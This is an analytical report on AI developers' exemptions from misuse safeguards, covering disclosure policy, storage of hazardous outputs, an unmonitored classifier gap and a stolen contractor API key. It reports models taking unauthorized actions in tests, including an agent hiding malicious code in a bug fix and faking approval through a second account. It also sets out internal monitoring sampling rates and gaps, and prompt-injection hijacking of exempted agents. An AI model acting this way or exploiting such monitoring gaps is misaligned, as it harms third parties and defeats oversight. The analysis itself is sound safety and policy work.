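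The need for renewal grows with time. If 2% of 10,000 approved accounts became unsuitable each year because a company changed owners, a project ended or an employee moved on, about 590 would be unsuitable after three years without checks. A yearly check that caught all of them would keep the number below 200, with an average of about 100. But if reviewers had the same 5% error rate as in the earlier vetting example, they would also wrongly cut off nearly 500 honest users every year. Yearly renewal therefore makes most sense for a small number of powerful exemptions, such as Specialized Access or work with dangerous pathogens. For the lowest tiers, an automatic question about whether the work has changed might be enough.

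### Known suspensions and appeals

The largest publicly known withdrawal from one of these programs occurred when OpenAI removed individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its own verification. Less is publicly known about exemptions withdrawn for misuse. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a biological case, but the researchers may have been using ordinary accounts. Without figures for suspensions, outsiders can't tell whether approved users rarely misuse the models or developers rarely catch them.

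In July 2026, the CVP page had an appeals section, where Anthropic acknowledged that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered a form for reporting mistakes. The September approval email linked to a similar form for reporting wrongful blocks. By December 2, the only option the page listed for rejected applicants was to reapply, and it listed no appeal for members whose access Anthropic had withdrawn. Reapplying helps applicants who have better documents to offer, but a customer wrongly suspected of misuse needs to know what it is accused of doing.

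Anthropic has an appeals process for ordinary accounts that it has flagged but not banned. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, from July 8, these users might have to provide a selfie and a passport or driver's license. An ID may resolve doubts about who owns the account, but it does little to explain a suspicious conversation.

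Because the customer holds the data, OpenAI can't read the conversation behind an alert from Private Safety Processing. A customer appealing a suspension can choose to send OpenAI the relevant material to prove its innocence. A bank or drug company might have to either reveal secrets that zero data retention was meant to protect or accept the suspension.

### Interruptions ordered by a government

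An approved customer can also lose access because of a government order unrelated to its conduct. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the export-control order of June 12 covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the defenders it had approved for Mythos.

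*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the industrial-security company Dragos and the network company Cisco kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a set of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, five days before Anthropic restored general access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

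Better records might mean that a future interruption affects fewer users. If Anthropic knew each approved user's nationality, it could cut off only the users an order covered. But Anthropic never sees the passports of colleagues added by a company's administrator. A hospital or power company that depends on an exempted model should probably have another way to keep working if it loses access, however well it follows the rules.

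### What revocation can't undo

Revocation stops the account's future requests, but the user keeps what they have learned and the results already on their computer. They can also continue with ordinary models, which still help with many parts of a project, or with open-weight models, which no developer can switch off.

How much harm revocation prevents depends on when it happens. Revoking access the morning after an attacker gets an exploit only stops them from getting another, while revoking access after a week could leave a biological weapon project unfinished.

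Timing also affects what the developer can find out. If police tell Anthropic about a dangerous customer within 30 days, its reviewers may be able to reconstruct what the model provided and warn the people at risk. If the tip comes two months later and nothing triggered a flag, Anthropic can close the account but may no longer have a record of what the model provided. If the customer had zero data retention, Anthropic may never have had one.

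## What happens to hazardous outputs

A developer that closes an account can't retrieve an exploit the user has already saved. By then there may be copies in a report, a colleague's inbox or an AI agent's notes. The danger from those copies depends on who stores them, who can read them and when somebody publishes the details.

### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Security researchers handle unpatched flaws through a long-standing custom called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and gives them a deadline to fix it before it is made public. If they miss the deadline, the finder usually publishes anyway, which puts pressure on companies that would rather ignore the problem. Once a patch is out, the finder waits again before releasing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

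Anthropic follows this practice for flaws it finds itself. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 16, 2026) shortened most of the waiting periods.

| Step | Flaws reported before January 1, 2027 | Flaws reported from that date |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | After 30 days | After 15 days |
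| Wait between a patch and full details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic explained that a 90-day window made sense when nobody else was likely to find the same bug for months. It now sees models rediscovering each other's bugs more often, but it didn't give a rate, which the case for shorter deadlines depends on heavily. If attackers had a 2% chance each month of finding a given flaw on their own, keeping it secret for 90 days instead of 30 would raise the risk that they find it in that time from 2% to about 6%. At 30% a month, the risk would rise from 30% to about 66%. Publishing an unpatched flaw certainly reveals it to attackers, so a shorter deadline helps mainly if it gets maintainers to finish the patch sooner.

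Many maintainers may not patch the flaws in time. At least 967 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22 still had no known patch on November 2, although some were probably false alarms or bugs the maintainers had decided not to fix. In November, Anthropic admitted that it still hadn't published some serious flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Delaying publication was probably safer, but maintainers may take the next deadline less seriously.

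Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress, and the company can adjust deadlines for unusually complex repairs. If the two disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view. This matters more under the new rules because severity now determines the deadline, and Claude tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do.

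OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publishing the flaws the company finds. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it may go ahead if the maintainer doesn't respond or act diligently, or if attackers are already using the flaw. This gives careful maintainers more time, but it also gives slow ones less reason to hurry. OpenAI restricts its disclosure mailing list to certain staff, who also check whether the company runs the affected software. That check is sensible, and it lets OpenAI protect itself before anyone else knows about the flaw.

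Both policies cover only flaws that the companies themselves find. An approved customer who finds a flaw in someone else's software has to choose a disclosure schedule or follow the rules of the relevant bug bounty program. Anthropic's CVP counts independent coordinated disclosure as permitted internal use, but its public rules set no deadline for disclosure.

### Storing flaws that nobody has fixed

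Anthropic may hold one of the most dangerous collections of these outputs. On November 2, its disclosure dashboard showed that outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 were duplicates of bugs that others had already reported. Anthropic attributes the backlog to a lack of staff time. Until it clears the backlog, anyone who stole the list would have thousands of confirmed flaws that maintainers might not know about.

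Six outside firms help with the review, so some of this material is also on their systems. Anthropic's public ledger limits what people can learn about each finding by listing a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Nobody can realistically work backwards from a hash to the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed its account. The ledger shows a finding's severity after Anthropic has told the maintainer, and the name of the software only when the disclosure window closes.

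Another way to reduce the backlog is to send maintainers the raw findings. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which scans the code of projects that sign up. Maintainers get the findings without waiting for human review, and Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to them. Maintainers learn of real flaws earlier but have to sort out the false alarms themselves.

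### Project Glasswing's confidentiality terms

When Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, it expected partners to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able." The agreements they signed also contained confidentiality terms. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that a non-disclosure agreement prevented partners from telling other organizations about critical flaws (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos, for example, should be able to warn smaller hospitals that use similar software.

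Anthropic loosened the terms in mid-May. A spokesperson told Reuters that there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA," but that partners had asked for confidentiality protections and Anthropic had built them into the agreements (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). Partners worried about revealing sensitive findings and about becoming targets. Gottheimer and Anthropic agree that the contracts contained a restriction, but disagree about what to call it and who wanted it. His office credits his letter for the change, while Anthropic said it had adapted the protections as the program matured.

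Since then, partners have generally been free to say that they belong to Glasswing and to share findings, tools and code at their discretion. They can share with anyone from regulators and other companies' security staff to volunteer open-source maintainers, including journalists and the general public. They must follow the norms of responsible disclosure, which Babu's report doesn't spell out. Each partner probably decides how long to wait before disclosing a finding.

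Wider sharing protects organizations that lack access to the model, but every additional person who knows about an unpatched flaw could leak it. A partner can reduce this risk by sharing a precaution instead of the flaw. The large hospital could tell the smaller ones to turn off a particular feature until Friday's update, without explaining how an attacker would use it. A clever attacker who saw this advice might still guess where to look, but would have to do much more work than one with a copy of the exploit.

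When Glasswing members moved to the CVP's Specialized tier in October, Anthropic let them keep their existing terms for the models they already used, so the May permissions presumably still apply to those models. Gottheimer had also asked OpenAI to allow sharing. OpenAI's August 2026 contract for TAC lists responsible disclosure as a permitted use and restricts the sharing of credentials and model access, but not of findings.

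### Why clients get a report and not the transcript

A working exploit is more dangerous to share than a description of the flaw, because the recipient can use it immediately. It also stays useful after the flaw is patched, because many organizations install updates late. Mythos Preview, for example, wrote an exploit for wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic said the exploit would let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites, and so set up a convincing fake bank website. The company delayed publishing its full technical analysis even though the maintainers had already fixed the flaw.

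This helps explain why a security firm that runs Claude for clients may give them only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't state its reasons, but several are easy to infer. Claude's raw output might contain a working exploit, passwords it found, or false findings that would waste the client's time. Anthropic has vetted the security firm but not the client's employees, who could forward the raw output to anyone. In OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, the workflows that partners develop also include human review.

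Reviewers can remove an exploit that the client doesn't need and still explain how to fix the flaw. In October, Anthropic gave a findings report and patched code as examples of acceptable deliverables, but its published rules don't specify what reviewers must remove. A report could therefore include a working exploit as proof that the flaw is real, and some clients will want one. An attacker can also learn about the flaw from patched code by comparing it with the old version.

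### Information hazards in biology

Coordinated disclosure relies on a patch eventually making the details safer to discuss, but a dangerous biological method has no patch, so the question is often whether to publish a detail at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for the risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

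The best-known dispute concerned H5N1 bird flu. By 2011, two research groups had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board recommended that *Nature* and *Science* leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of publication argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both journals published them that year. The Dutch government also required one of the researchers, Ron Fouchier, to get an export license before sending his paper to *Science*.

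Few general rules stop scientists from publishing such results. A 1985 US presidential directive leaves federally funded basic research unrestricted as far as possible, and makes classification the means of controlling results that threaten national security. Classification works poorly for university laboratories because many of the people who need the results have no security clearance. A US policy published in May 2024 asked institutions and funders to plan for the risks of dangerous pathogen research, including how to communicate the research. A year later, President Trump ordered the government to revise or replace that policy.

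These rules mostly concern experiments and papers. If a model gives an approved virologist a detailed protocol that she never tries, there may be no experiment or paper for a committee or journal to review. The protocol could still be useful to someone else who finds it in her files.

OpenAI's terms for biology research don't require researchers to store outputs securely, delete them or have anyone review them before publication. A researcher's institution might have its own rules, but OpenAI doesn't ask about them in these terms.

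Programs could reasonably add storage rules, such as requiring an institution to keep sensitive protocols in a folder that only the project team can open and to record who reads them. Letting the developer veto publication would be much harder to justify, because the company might suppress findings that embarrass it. Funders, institutions and journals are better suited to decide what is published, although the H5N1 case shows that they can find it difficult too.

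### Copies the user doesn't control

The developer may have a copy of every hazardous answer, at least while it stores conversations for monitoring, and it keeps flagged conversations longer than others. Someone who broke into that store would find a selection of the most dangerous exchanges, perhaps including exploits that target named companies. Having each customer store its own conversations would avoid creating one large target, but attackers would then have many smaller targets, some poorly defended.

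Customers can inadvertently send out more copies of hazardous outputs. A tester whose legitimate request is blocked may want to paste the whole exchange into a support ticket, where staff outside the monitoring team could read it. OpenAI asks users who report such blocks for "a brief redacted description of the task."

Shared folders are a more common problem. An exemption controls who can make the model write an exploit, but not who can read the file afterwards. If a red team saves its exploits in the company's main code repository, every programmer there can open them. A classifier might react if one of those programmers loaded the file into an ordinary Claude session, because Anthropic's checks cover files that the model reads, but the programmer could still copy the exploit without using a model.

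An agent's memory can also carry material from one session to another. Some agents write notes so they can continue a long task the next day. Notes from an exempted session might contain a password or half of an exploit, and a later session with normal safeguards could load them for a different user. The simplest precaution is to give exempted agents separate memory and clear it when the engagement ends.

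Hazardous outputs last longest when they become training data, because deleting a transcript doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. An archived edition of Anthropic's commercial terms gives customers ownership of outputs and bars the company from training models on content from paid services. Customers can waive that protection by turning on Development Partner Mode, which, according to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, allows Anthropic to use the data they submit, including to train models. The clause makes no exception for exempted sessions, though Anthropic applies supplemental terms to certain models. Individuals who hold Defense Access on a Pro or Max plan come under Anthropic's consumer terms, so the commercial ban on training may not cover them.

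Exempted conversations would be valuable training material because they show how real virologists and penetration testers phrase legitimate requests, which could help a developer reduce false positives for everyone else. Training classifiers on them is safer than training the main model, because a classifier produces a score and can't write out an exploit it has seen. Training the main model on them could make it better at the dangerous work, and the developer would then rely more on other safeguards to keep ordinary users from using that ability.

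This problem is larger on human-feedback platforms, where paid contractors converse with or rate models to produce training and testing data. The 133 million contractor exchanges that ran without Anthropic's biological classifiers may contain very few hazardous answers, but even one in a million would be 133. Finding them before they enter a dataset would require a filter. Anthropic could run the classifiers it had switched off after the conversations end, which would avoid interrupting contractors.

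### What the published terms cover

The table compares four sets of public terms. "Silent" means that the terms don't address the point for outputs in the user's hands.

| | CVP rules, December 2, 2026 | Glasswing, as Anthropic described it in May 2026 | OpenAI's TAC contract, August 2026 | OpenAI's biology terms, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Who may read outputs | Clients see only reviewed work; silent on colleagues | Partners decide | Silent | Silent |
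| Onward sharing | No raw output to clients; independent disclosure allowed | Allowed, inside and outside the program | Responsible disclosure allowed; no help for abusers | Silent |
| Deletion | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Publication | Coordinated disclosure allowed; silent on timing | Allowed within disclosure norms | Responsible disclosure allowed; silent on timing | Silent |

Rules on hazardous outputs may exist even where the terms discussed here contain none. OpenAI attaches both of its sets of terms to a general service contract, and large customers may have negotiated their own. CVP applicants accept further terms in Anthropic's portal, and firms that serve clients sign a separate addendum. Banks and universities also often have their own policies on confidential files.

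The lack of a stated deletion rule matters most when a customer leaves a program. A testing firm that loses Red Team Access can keep every exploit it made, and so can an employee who copied them before resigning. A duty to delete would be hard to enforce because the developer can't inspect the firm's computers, and legitimate testers sometimes need old exploits to check that a fix still works. But an honest firm would follow a rule to delete exploits it no longer needs, which would leave less for a later intruder to steal.

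## Exemptions for the developer's own staff, contractors and testers

Besides customers, a developer's researchers, contractors and outside testers also use models without misuse classifiers, because their jobs involve producing hazardous material. Researchers may need dangerous answers to train the next classifier on. Contractors try to provoke models to find their weak points, and outside testers want to measure what a model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

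Anthropic lists the entry requirements for CVP customers on a public page. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have a similar page for employees that sets out who may work without classifiers, on what and for how long. Most of what outsiders know comes from two long assessments of its own risks that Anthropic published in February and August 2026, especially the failures disclosed in the second. Constantin wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

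### Rules and records for staff

The clearest published procedure for staff is the review Anthropic carries out before letting them use a new model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this review for Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company doesn't plan to release. Anthropic first deployed Model 2 on a limited scale, in places with better controls. These reviews are short, consist mostly of discussions among key people, and rely largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. They assess the risk that the model itself might misbehave, so they don't determine which employees should get unrestricted help with virology.

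An appendix to Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. Software reads a sample of the stored traffic. The security blog ai.rud.is lists the sampling rates for most internal users in its post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Internal traffic | Share that the software reads |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | All |
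| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Actions by common coding agents that might have a real effect | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, and not consistently |

A second program filters out false alarms, and researchers read roughly 50 of the remaining cases each week. Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, although it logs most of that traffic.

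According to Mowshowitz, the software looks for misbehavior by the model, namely deceiving the user, sabotage, weakening security and trying to avoid being watched. If an employee asks for a dangerous protocol and the model provides it, the model hasn't deceived anyone or sabotaged anything, so the software may find nothing wrong. The software would also probably never read the exchange, because a plain question and answer involves no tools and the sampling rate is 0.02%. At that rate, if an employee asked 500 such questions, the chance that the software read any of them would be just under 10%. Anthropic could still search its logs if somebody gave it a reason to suspect her.

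The logs also have gaps. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from the August report in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found the agents only because of the deletions. It believes the agent deleted the jobs by mistake while trying to delete its own, but can't confirm this without a record. New controls would very likely have prevented the permission bypass, but as of the August report, offline monitoring didn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

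An employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system. The tester found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic described the known weaknesses only in the unredacted report, to keep them out of search results and training data. That is a sensible precaution against a model that might use them, but the public can't judge how easily an employee could exploit them.

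An agent can also hold an exemption, and an outsider might take control of it through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a web page or file that the agent will read. The August report considers whether someone could hijack an exempted agent with broad internet access and use it to work on a biological weapon. Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help this way. This is partly because hijacked agents would also provide free computing for ordinary work, so people have a strong financial motive to build a system for hijacking them, but no significant one is known to have succeeded.

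This is good evidence against large-scale hijacking. It is weaker evidence against one patient attacker who knows which agent is exempt, because he needs dozens of answers, while someone who wants free computing needs thousands of hours of it. The attacker would still have to get the answers back unnoticed, which is easier if the agent can post to the internet.

### The human-feedback platforms

The largest known exemption at Anthropic was accidental. The company first put models behind biological classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the human-feedback platforms that its paid contractors use. About 50,000 people had access, five times as many as in the largest customer exemption for which Anthropic has given a number, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

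Constantin reports from the August document that the cause was a flag meant only for internal use. Traffic from the platforms carried this flag, which stopped the classifiers from blocking anything. It also kept the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer received an alert. Anthropic still had the conversations, but nobody had a reason to search them.

The flag also shows that Anthropic had a working setting that exempted internal traffic from the biological classifiers and from the records they produce. Anthropic mistakenly applied this setting to tens of thousands of outside workers, whom vendors had hired and vetted. It later found that the screening at many of these vendors was too weak to keep out even the people the classifiers were there to stop: individuals or small groups with limited resources who want known chemical or biological weapons.

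Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations on any topic. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a person with such aims could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming, where contractors write harmful requests on purpose. Trained refusals may have stopped some of those requests. But contractors on these platforms help produce training data, so some may have been using models whose safety training wasn't finished.

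This gap arose without a clever attack, and simple engineering might have closed it sooner. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends controlling logging separately from blocking and regularly sending a known harmful input through each safeguard to confirm that it still reacts. If Anthropic had sent one such input through the platforms every week, it would have found the fault in days instead of eleven months.

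That test works only on systems that somebody thinks to include. Anthropic's February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface," so a testing program built from the same list would have skipped them. Comparing totals would be a better safeguard against forgotten systems, and the blog post suggests something similar. The model's servers would count every conversation, the classifier would count every conversation it scored, and the two numbers should match. In this case they would have differed by millions, even if nobody had remembered the platforms.

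### How Anthropic reviewed the conversations

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent on the platforms during the affected period for harmful biological content. Constantin gives the results.

| Transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 | |
| From Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not stated |
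| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

An important strength of the review is that the scanner had many chances to detect a weapon project, which Anthropic has long assumed would need help over weeks or months. If the scanner had a 50% chance of flagging each harmful question, independently of the others, its chance of missing 30 in a row would be about one in a billion. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a disguise that gets past the scanner once will probably get past it again. But a contractor who asked plainly for dangerous help over several weeks would almost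 certainly have had at least one transcript flagged.

It is less certain that a person then read that transcript. Anthropic's footnote identifies red-teaming as a route an attacker could use, since the vendor pays red-teamers to ask questions such as how to culture a pathogen. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. A small team could have read the other 348 in perhaps a week or two, which seems little work after 133 million unprotected exchanges.

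Most of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams probably came from people whose job is to test biological safeguards, and the company could check that by comparing names with assignments. But if reviewers set these transcripts aside only because employees had written them, the review could not have caught an employee misusing the model.

The scanner could also miss harmful conversations. According to Constantin, it examined what people typed. If it didn't also read the model's answers, a harmless-looking question that drew a dangerous reply could have passed, much as attackers once got past Anthropic's separate filters by using code words. There is no public figure for how many harmful conversations the scanner would catch. In cybersecurity tests by Alfano and colleagues, a general-purpose model missed far more harmful passages than a purpose-built probe did. Those tests covered a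 different subject and used a different model, so they only suggest that an instructed general model may be less reliable than a trained classifier.

Short conversations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each contractor averaged about 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months, so someone could have asked one question a day in separate chats, each brief and fairly innocent. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to group the transcripts by person and read each person's questions in order. The public accounts of the review mention flagged transcripts but not flagged people.

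None of this suggests that misuse occurred. People who want to build biological weapons are rare, and few of them would think to apply for a job rating chatbot answers. Given the review's findings, large, obvious misuse is unlikely, but the review is much weaker evidence against misuse by a careful person in a red-teaming role. No outside body had checked the review by mid-August. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had been able to request an external review of these reports since April but had not done so.

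### The revised risk estimate

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible." The gap was open at the time. In August the company went back and changed that rating to "low." (It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low that month, for unrelated reasons, and most press coverage was about that change.)

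Anthropic raised its risk estimate even though its review found no misuse, because it had learned that a safeguard it described as working had been off for tens of thousands of people, and that its own assessment had overlooked the systems they used. It wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us." This is the right inference, and Mowshowitz agreed that such undiscovered issues should be the main worry. He wrote that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a path with no classifier on it rather than a jailbreak.

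Anthropic's February case for safety rested largely on how hard the classifiers were to trick, but testers who attack a classifier learn nothing about traffic that bypasses it. The company was offering tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak during months when ordinary contractors could avoid the classifiers without one.

It is hard to say how much the estimate changed, because Anthropic doesn't attach numbers to "very low" and "low." Mowshowitz considers the distinction mostly a matter of impression. Anthropic did acknowledge in the revision that its February judgment was too favorable. It said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps.

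### The contractors' API key

In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using it to reach models unrelated to their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then restricting to chosen defenders. The model ran there without biological classifiers that block misuse.

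Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data, or enter the company's main networks. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic checked the logs and considered the risk low. He agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have been working on a weapon, and worries more that someone might have collected the model's answers to train a competing model.

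This was probably the same episode as the Mythos Preview leak that Bloomberg reported that month, or part of it. Both involved a vendor's environment, someone who worked for a contractor, and about two weeks of access to the same model. The accounts differ on how the users got in, so there may have been more than one route.

The response took only ninety minutes from the tip but weeks from the first unauthorized use, and Anthropic's own monitoring didn't trigger it. Restricting each key to the models a labeling project needs would have limited the damage even if nobody had noticed the theft. The contractors' work evidently didn't require Mythos Preview, so the platform had no good reason to give them access to it.

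Both cases on these platforms ended in April. The investigation of the key may have led Anthropic to discover that the classifiers were missing, because anyone who examined what the contractors had been able to do would have seen that nothing was blocking their biology questions.

### Testers outside the company

Anthropic first described plans for exemptions in October 2024 and gave safety testing as its only example. An evaluator whose request is refused learns that the safeguard works, but not what would happen if it failed. Government institutes and organizations like METR therefore sometimes receive models with reduced safeguards.

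Tests in July 2026 showed that models can take unauthorized actions even when the tester is trustworthy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 and other models with their normal safeguards off and gave them access to the internet. ai.rud.is reports that AISI ran one challenge 122 times between July 25 and 28. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorized action against real targets. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers were also disabled.

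In the most serious case, the agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. AISI says no harm resulted.

A classifier that blocks exploit code does so whether a person asked for the code or the model wrote it unprompted. A developer that lifts the cyber classifiers for a tester therefore also removes a restraint on the model's own actions. That may not matter much when a human red team decides what to run, but it matters a great deal when an agent works alone with an internet connection. Vetting can't make up for the loss, because it examines the tester's intentions, and the failure here came from the model and the test environment.

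The episode also showed that when outsiders run a test, they hold the evidence. When Anthropic published its August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of its model's attacks. An evaluator has good reasons to keep its records independent of the company it evaluates. But the developer may need to know within hours whether a model running under an exemption is attacking third parties, because other testers and customers could be running the same model.

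Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discovered the break-ins only through a large review of past tests, which it began after events at OpenAI.

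In that review, Anthropic had examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked which models, dates and kinds of test those runs included, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents. The office also asked which of the company's internal systems a compromised model could have reached. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

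After these incidents, Anthropic asked organizations that test its unreleased models to commit to best practices. Read literally, this request wouldn't have covered AISI's test of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released to approved users in June. Anthropic may well apply the same practices to tests of released models. It would make little sense not to, since the danger depends on the missing safeguards and the internet connection, not on whether the model has been released.

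The incidents suggest that such practices should include three safeguards. Before each test, someone other than the person who configured it should confirm that the agent can reach only the intended targets. If a test needs the internet, a person or a separate monitor should watch it as it runs and be able to stop it. The tester should also agree in advance to tell the developer promptly about any action against an outsider, with enough of the transcript to show what happened.

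Instructions to the model are a poor substitute for these controls. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when AISI replayed the supply-chain attack, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

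## Who approves an exemption and what interests they have

Employees, customers and outside testers can work without the usual safeguards only if someone allows it or, as happened on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, makes a mistake. Anthropic has published more about these decisions than its rivals have, but it mostly attributes them to "we," so outsiders can't tell which team decides or who could overrule that team.

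### Who decides what

| Decision | Who makes it, as far as Anthropic's documents show |
|---|---|
| Changes to the safety framework | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| The terms of the CVP | Anthropic; no team named |
| Applications for Defense Access and Red Team Access | Anthropic; no team named |
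| Applications for Specialized Access | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government; no agency named |
| Which of a customer's staff get access | The customer's administrator |
| Who uses Claude Gov on classified networks | The US government, through clearances and network access |
| Which Anthropic staff work without classifiers | Not stated |

Setting the criteria and deciding individual cases are separate powers, and an outsider can have a say in only one of them. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in August, it asked outside experts to comment. They could influence which questions the classifier allows for everybody, but they didn't decide individual exemptions. Anthropic has not described any outside approval of the CVP's terms, which it changed several times in the autumn of 2026.

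Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, comes closest to being a named approver. Under version 3.4 of the framework, the officer approves relevant deployment decisions and checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy. A contract for up to 10,000 exemptions would probably count as major, but the policy doesn't define "major". In 2025 Anthropic also required the officer to reconsider the safeguards before the company offered a significantly new form of access that might make them harder to enforce. Launching an exemption program might fall under that rule, but approving one more laboratory probably wouldn't.

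The same officer also interprets the framework. The officer and the chief executive give final approval to the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic judges how well its exemptions work. An officer who wrongly approved a large exemption would later help approve the company's account of that exemption.

Sales staff also take part, though no document authorizes them to approve anyone. Anthropic's account teams send the form for Mythos access to cloud customers with a committed contract. They also take questions from Amazon Bedrock customers seeking an exemption from data retention, which those customers currently need to join the CVP. The first contact for what is probably the program's least supervised arrangement is an employee whose job is to look after the customer. Who makes the final decision on these exemptions isn't public.

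Cloud companies and other platforms mostly direct customers to the AI developer. For example, a platform built on Claude gives its customer an enrollment link, and the customer then applies to Anthropic.

After approval, the customer's administrator chooses who gets access. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic limits that choice to the team named in the application. Its published rules don't require a second administrator to agree, and they don't prohibit administrators from adding themselves.

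### Approvals inside the company

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published who approves exemptions for their own staff. They also do not appear to have published any rule that requires a second approver or stops managers from approving exemptions for their own teams, though they may well have such rules internally.

Anthropic sometimes lets customers and staff fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and it normally screens those examples for harmful content. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company wrote that it turns this screening off in a very limited number of cases "that involve company personnel." It negotiates each case separately and considers only especially low-risk uses. That limit is sensible, but the report doesn't identify who negotiates for the company.

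In August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Some employees will still need to run these agents on purpose, so someone must have the authority to approve it. Anthropic did not name an approver in its announcement.

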